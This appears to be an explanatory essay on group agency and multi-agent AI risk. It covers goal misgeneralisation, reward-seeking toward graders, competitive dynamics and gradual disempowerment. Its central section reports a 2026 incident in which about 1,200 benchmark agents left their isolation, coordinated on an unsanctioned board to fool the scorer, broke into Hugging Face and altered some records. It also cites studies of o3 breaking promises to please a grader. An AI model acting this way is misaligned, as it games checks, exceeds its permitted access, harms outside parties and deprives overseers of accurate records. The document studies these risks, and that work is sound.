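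A team could also fail when some of the work was unattractive. Three agents had five rounds to divide three jobs among themselves, and they knew that the project would fail if any job remained unclaimed. When two of the jobs paid very little for the time they took, the agents left those jobs for one another, and the project failed in all three runs even though no agent wanted it to.

Huang and colleagues report that warnings in the prompt often did not stop such behaviour when it was advantageous and nothing in the environment prevented it. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that teams of individually well-trained agents can act in misaligned ways together, finding solutions that are more effective but less ethical.

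### What makes a group an agent

These experiments show that a group can do things that its members neither intended nor would have done alone. That isn't enough to make a group an agent, because the same is true of drivers in a traffic jam. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. List gave their three conditions in the interview with Franklin and Rachman: the system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue those goals.

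A crowd moving through a station is not itself an agent. Each person sees where they are going, and the crowd may form neat lanes, but nothing in it keeps track of where the crowd as a whole is or tries to move it anywhere.

A company can meet all three conditions. Its accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its board adopts targets, and its staff sign contracts and hire people to reach them. List thinks such groups were humanity's first artificial agents, and mentions the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest surviving examples. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that AI systems and organised groups therefore raise similar moral and legal questions.

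List and Pettit argue that "the company wants to launch the drug" is not just shorthand for what most of its directors want. Their best-known argument for this is about how votes combine. Suppose three directors agree that the company should launch a drug only if it is both safe and likely to sell.

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
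| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. The company therefore needs a procedure for deciding, such as voting on the first two questions and acting on the answers. With this procedure, it will launch a drug that two of its three directors think it shouldn't launch. The votes and the procedure together fully explain what the company does, but anyone who knew only that most of the directors opposed the launch would predict the wrong decision.

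The naming-game population is closer to the crowd. A large population returns to its favoured word after many kinds of disturbance, so, like a ball in a bowl, it fits Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system. But it has a target only in the sense that the ball does, because each agent remembers only its own last five meetings and nothing combines those memories. If somebody began penalising agents for using the favoured word, each would respond to its own score, and none would look for a way to restore the word.

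Good judgement doesn't make a group an agent either. List describes a study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller took a class's multiple-choice exams and gave an imaginary student the most common answer to each question. This student did far better than the average real one, but the class has no goals as a class and doesn't do anything with its answers. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time, and a larger group does better still. The news experiment went wrong because its seven agents trusted the same popular outlets, so their mistakes weren't independent and their agreement was little better evidence than one agent's opinion.

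### A goal that none of the parts has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, includes the view that a collective of narrow tools may be usefully described as having a goal, even if none of the tools has it. Suppose a supermarket uses one program to forecast sales, another to choose suppliers and a third to plan lorry routes. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the second program picks another, and if a bridge closes, the third finds a different road. Together the programs keep the shelves full, although none of them contains a representation of a full shelf.

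The description "it wants to keep the shelves full" predicts how the system will respond to an obstacle, so it passes the test that the lectern failed in the discussion of the intentional stance. The three programs also come closer to meeting List's conditions than the naming-game population does, because they share stock figures and act on the outside world. But the description stops predicting the system's behaviour outside the programs' narrow range, since no program will look for tins that a customer has hidden behind the cereal.

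The weakness of this view is that we can't use it to predict which collections of tools will behave like this. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) notes that Hammond and colleagues list emergent agency among the factors that increase risk, and it makes a similar complaint about taxonomies of risk in general. A taxonomy can establish that groups collude or drift, but not which rules of interaction are enough to make them do so. The prediction is easy in the supermarket, because an engineer connected the programs for that purpose, but much harder when the agents find each other.

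### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

That happened in July 2026, in the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's authors estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks came across other agents while looking for ways to cheat.

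Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. On its main day, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

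The agents soon divided up the work. The one that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Other agents specialised, recruited helpers or took charge of the attack.

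The agents also developed customs for working together, such as naming an owner for each job and letting others veto a plan. When one owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for a veto and then took over the job. The owner thanked it on returning. Agents often followed these customs sensibly, but coordination sometimes failed. One agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work, and another gave its peers only about forty seconds to object to a risky proposal.

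Some agents endangered their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay, and gave in after another agent told it the result would save hundreds. But an agent that had proposed one kind of experiment later abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too great.

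Many of the agents that volunteered thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and had already seen something that would disqualify them. The investigators believe OpenAI had no such check. If so, the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it appeared in 97 cases, finding solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, following an assignment in 25, and helping peers in 21. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30.

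These figures are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for most of their analysis. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its analysis may make the agents look more reasonable or better coordinated than they were. Some records were incomplete, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI also removed some details to protect its intellectual property. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour.

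### Did the group want anything?

The board fits List's three conditions much better than the naming-game population does. It held a shared record of findings and plans that no single agent had produced. Hundreds of agents shared the goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and they acted on real computers to reach it. When one approach failed, the coordinator gave agents another to try, and when an agent stopped running, others often continued its work. The agents were more like the lorry drivers who restore their roadblock than the commuters who happen to cause a jam.

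The comparison with a company is less convincing. The coordinator directed only part of the work, and no procedure settled what the whole board would do. On 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. The attack then faded, whereas a firm that lost its managers would usually appoint new ones. The teams around the coordinator probably did form a loose group agent for a few days, but it is more doubtful that the 1,200 as a whole did.

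In the behavioural sense, these teams seem to have wanted to fool the scorer. Each agent's desire to pass its own task could also explain much of their behaviour, since sharing discoveries was a sensible way to do that. But it doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chances for the rest. If each agent had cared only about its own score, we would expect far fewer volunteers, especially among agents with plenty of budget left, yet at least one such agent agreed to sacrifice its run.

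Another possible explanation for the sacrifices is that the agents treated messages on the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and one agent wrote, "We should obey collective." If so, the volunteers need not have cared about their peers. The group could still be an agent, just as employees who follow orders without caring about the company's goals can still make up a company that pursues them.

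None of this requires ill will. One reason to break into Hugging Face was to learn about the scorer. The coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to hack for their tasks, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when the agents found no connection. By the counterfactual test for intention, this suggests that the break-in was a means to an end, because an agent that wanted to hurt the company would have had no reason to stop there.

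Indifference, or something close to it, fits better. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent did refuse to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a real person for access to some data, and complied when a third agent vetoed this as social engineering. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The responsibility gap is also small, because people at OpenAI chose the tasks and were supposed to keep the agents apart.

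Being in a group may also have weakened the agents' restraint. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent working alone could not have cited its peers.

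## What this means for aligning AI systems

Suppose thousands of job seekers each have an AI assistant that writes and sends their applications. One could try to align three things. The *training objective* is whatever earned the assistant a high score during training. The *pursued goal* is what the finished assistant steers towards. The *collective outcome* is what happens to applicants and employers once everybody uses such an assistant.

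An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its training objective is right. The developer may have rewarded honest letters that suit the job, but if the good letters in training were also long, the assistant may have learned to write long letters instead.

The collective outcome can also be bad when each system pursues the right goal. Suppose each assistant wants exactly what its user wants, and can send a hundred job application letters as easily as ten. If every assistant sends a hundred, each applicant's share of the letters stays the same, and so does their chance of an interview, roughly. But employers receive ten times as many letters and will read them less carefully. Anyone who goes back to sending ten will have about a tenth of the others' chance of an interview.

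Sometimes the objective itself is wrong, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. In one experiment it describes, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more often correct. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers trained small language models on a score that left out part of what mattered, and found a gap between that score and a hidden measure of safety. Tests of the same models before training confirmed that training had caused the gap.

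### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal from a correct objective comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

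Only the coin had ever earned points, so the objective was not at fault. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues a different goal from the one training rewarded. It can be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because the agent can still act competently towards the wrong goal.

For this to happen, the training has to be varied enough to teach general skills, and some other goal has to fit the rewards just as well. The system is more likely to learn the other goal if that goal is simpler, or if progress towards it is easier to see. In a second game, the agent earned points by opening chests with keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests,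 although the extra keys were useless. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to go for useless keys in the maze study may have a similar origin.

The problem was fairly easy to reduce in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, whereas nobody has a list of everything that accompanied reward during a large language model's training.

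### Goals that survive later training

Developers train language models in several stages, so a goal from an early stage might survive a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for this in 108 small agents that navigated mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. They trained 96 of the agents on a second object, then offered every agent pairs of objects, including some it had never seen.

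The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young worked out a ranking from some of an agent's choices, and it predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features that had earned a reward only in the first.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent gives each colour and each shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's colour and shape equally until they add up to 4.

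1. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and cross a value of 2.
2. The developer then switches to a black cross. It is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to each feature, which leaves black at 1 and cross at 3.
3. Offered a red ring or a black ring, the agent prefers the red one, although its most recent rewards were all for black objects.

The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. In these agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the choices almost as well, so order probably matters less than my example suggests. These networks were tiny and learned from images, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

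Language models sometimes generalise in surprising ways. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a model misbehave on many others. But the most direct evidence about what large models pursue comes from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research.

### The model and its grader

In training, an automated *grader* scores what a model does. When the grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two, using two copies of a model trained on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs,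 while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise.

Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

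The method deals with two problems. A model that reads about the grader in its prompt may suspect that it is being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in one example, where it sided with the users. A model that learned only what the grader rewards might also assume that people like the same thing, so in the documents, what the grader rewards conflicts with what people like.

The o3 versions had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released model behaved, and o3 is now old. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of something similar in newer models. Anthropic found traces of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone is not a goal, but when Anthropic suppressed the representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour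 changed and its training score fell, which suggests that the representation was affecting what the model did.

This is harder to correct than the CoinRun agent's habit. Developers can correct that habit by moving the coin away from the wall during training, but a model that correctly predicts its grader gets full marks however varied the tasks are. More varied tasks help only if the grading also improves. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about flattery. High user ratings are equally consistent with helping people and with getting them to say they were helped, and models seem to have learned some of the second.

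### When every system does what its user wants

Now suppose that developers solve this problem, and every AI system pursues exactly what its *principal* wants, meaning the person or organisation it serves. The argument that this would not be enough has three premises:

1. Competition rewards some kinds of behaviour whatever the competitors want.
2. Aligned systems serve principals who compete with each other.
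3. A system that serves its principal well will usually adopt the behaviour that competition rewards, because otherwise its principal loses.

The collective outcome can therefore be one that no principal wants, as with the job applications. The pricing programs fit this less well, since the shops that owned them were presumably happy with high prices and only the customers lost.

The third premise is the weakest, because some principals would rather lose than do harm. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If those ten keep doing better than the rest, fewer boats will turn back on later trips. Even a few unscrupulous competitors can put pressure on everyone else.

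*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member.

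Unlike the walkers, who all intend to reach the restaurant, nobody in Critch's main story intends the result. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case against them. By the time people realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them, and industry gradually uses up the land, water and air that people need.

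Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps replacing slower ways of producing things with faster ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds that market roles such as producer and consumer explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

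If a government shuts down one automated company, others take its customers, which restores the overall pattern even though none of them is trying to restore it. So changing one company or one AI model may achieve very little compared with changing the incentives for all of them. Critch thinks both kinds of change are valuable and probably necessary. However, the stories show only that the process is conceivable. They assume that firms quickly adopt whatever is most efficient, but one reader objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

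### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the usual safeguards might stop working. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because both need them. About 60% of American national income pays for labour. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them, and soldiers who come from the population may refuse to fire on it.

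If AI does most of the work, these reasons become weaker, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder version, people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of the same resources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents.

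The best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. One exception is Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and still is. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, though Norway still needs its citizens to run the country.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy necessities, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend part of their profits lobbying against the tax.

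The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. It quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but that is one person's judgement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far, but it is more doubtful that people would see all this coming and let it happen.

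### Would good advice be enough?

The main reply to Critch, which Paul Christiano pressed in 2021, is that people with well-aligned assistants would foresee such a disaster and agree to prevent it. Christiano would call an automated chief executive misaligned if it kept the board content from day to day while the company drifted away from what the board really wants. An aligned one would warn the board, and the government's own assistants would warn the government.

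Another critic added that a handful of governments have enough power to force a slowdown. They regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. If advisers they trusted told them everyone was about to die, they would probably act.

Good forecasts don't solve the problem by themselves. Even if all the job applicants' assistants predicted the flood of letters, each would still have a reason to send a hundred. The applicants need an enforceable agreement. This is easiest to reach when there are few parties, each would lose everything without it, and cheating is easy to see. Human extinction may meet the first two conditions, so the reply is fairly strong against the ending of Critch's story. It is weaker against the milder scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where each step makes somebody better off and no single step is an emergency.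 By the time people agree that they have lost too much influence, they may have too little left to reverse the change.

Critch's argument also depends heavily on how much it costs to look after people, which Christiano thought was very little. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their returns, while a careful minority reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, the minority will be about 6,900 times richer by the time the others are 10,000 times richer, so its wealth relative to theirs will have fallen by less than a third. But if keeping people in charge halved the minority's growth rate, it would be only 100 times richer by then, and its relative wealth would have fallen to a hundredth of what it was. Critch's argument therefore works only if human supervision slows growth substantially, rather than just adding an expense.

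### Systems that predict instead of acting

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would develop theories from data and answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

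This proposal addresses the gap between the training objective and the goal the system pursues, because a system that pursues nothing in the world can't pursue the wrong thing. The main objection is that a user can easily turn good predictions into actions with a short program that repeatedly queries the system for the best next step, as in the paperclip story. Companies would have a commercial reason to do this.

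A predictor also does little about collective outcomes. Competitors can use accurate forecasts to compete harder, and a guardrail may miss small risks that add up. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If 200 agents each take an action with an independent 0.5% chance, the guardrail allows them all, yet the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. To prevent this, somebody would have to set a limit for all the agents together.

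### Testing whole groups

Developers could test groups of agents as well as single ones. Results from the naming game suggest testing groups of several sizes, because a large group may settle on a convention that a small one would not. The groups should also include other companies' models, since deployed agents will interact with them.

Tests of groups of agents should check results against the facts, not just count how many agents agree. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that an unusual case can make similar agents all fail in the same way at once.

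Such tests can reveal a gap between what each agent pursues and what the group does, but they don't close it. The main objection is that they can't reproduce the conditions that matter. In the naming game, researchers could simulate a million agents because each had only 1,365 possible memories. With ten words to choose from instead of two, each would have had about ten billion. Real agents also read long documents and meet strangers who weren't in the test. Passing a group test is therefore only modest evidence of safety, although failing one is a good reason not to deploy the agents together.

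### Changing the rules between agents

A third approach leaves the agents' goals alone and changes the incentives for them or their owners. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that this should begin before the agents interact, when people choose which agents to use. They imagine two firms whose agents will negotiate a contract. Each firm can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards the second firm.

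| Choice of agents | First firm gains | Second firm gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, second firm has the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first firm does best with the cheap model, and the second with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other firm does. These choices put them in the middle row, although both would prefer the top one. If the platform hosting the negotiation bans the tool, they move to the bottom row, which has the highest total, but the second firm is slightly worse off than without the ban.

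A mediator can sometimes achieve its aim without banning anything or paying anyone. Suppose two firms each lose 2 if their agents use different message formats. If both agents use ordinary language, the first firm gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both use a structured format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is now the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

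Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of language models bargaining with each other to estimate what would happen if two people each chose one of 13 models. Restricting the choice to certain Gemini models raised the total gain by about 11%, but allowing one more Gemini model could have led to a worse result than no restriction. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to people who followed the recommendation raised the total by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original total.

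These remedies directly address the gap between individual goals and collective outcomes, but they need a mediator with control over the setting. A platform can set rules for its own users, whereas no one has such control over competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more people lose by following a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get round it, and that countries refusing to adopt it may pull ahead of those that do.

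The most serious objection concerns whose welfare the mediator promotes. Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly measure welfare by adding up the gains of the people who choose the agents. By that measure, a mediator between two shops with pricing programs should help them charge the monopoly price. They accept that a mediator may also need to count outsiders, here the shops' customers. But a platform paid by the shops has little reason to count them unless a regulator makes it.
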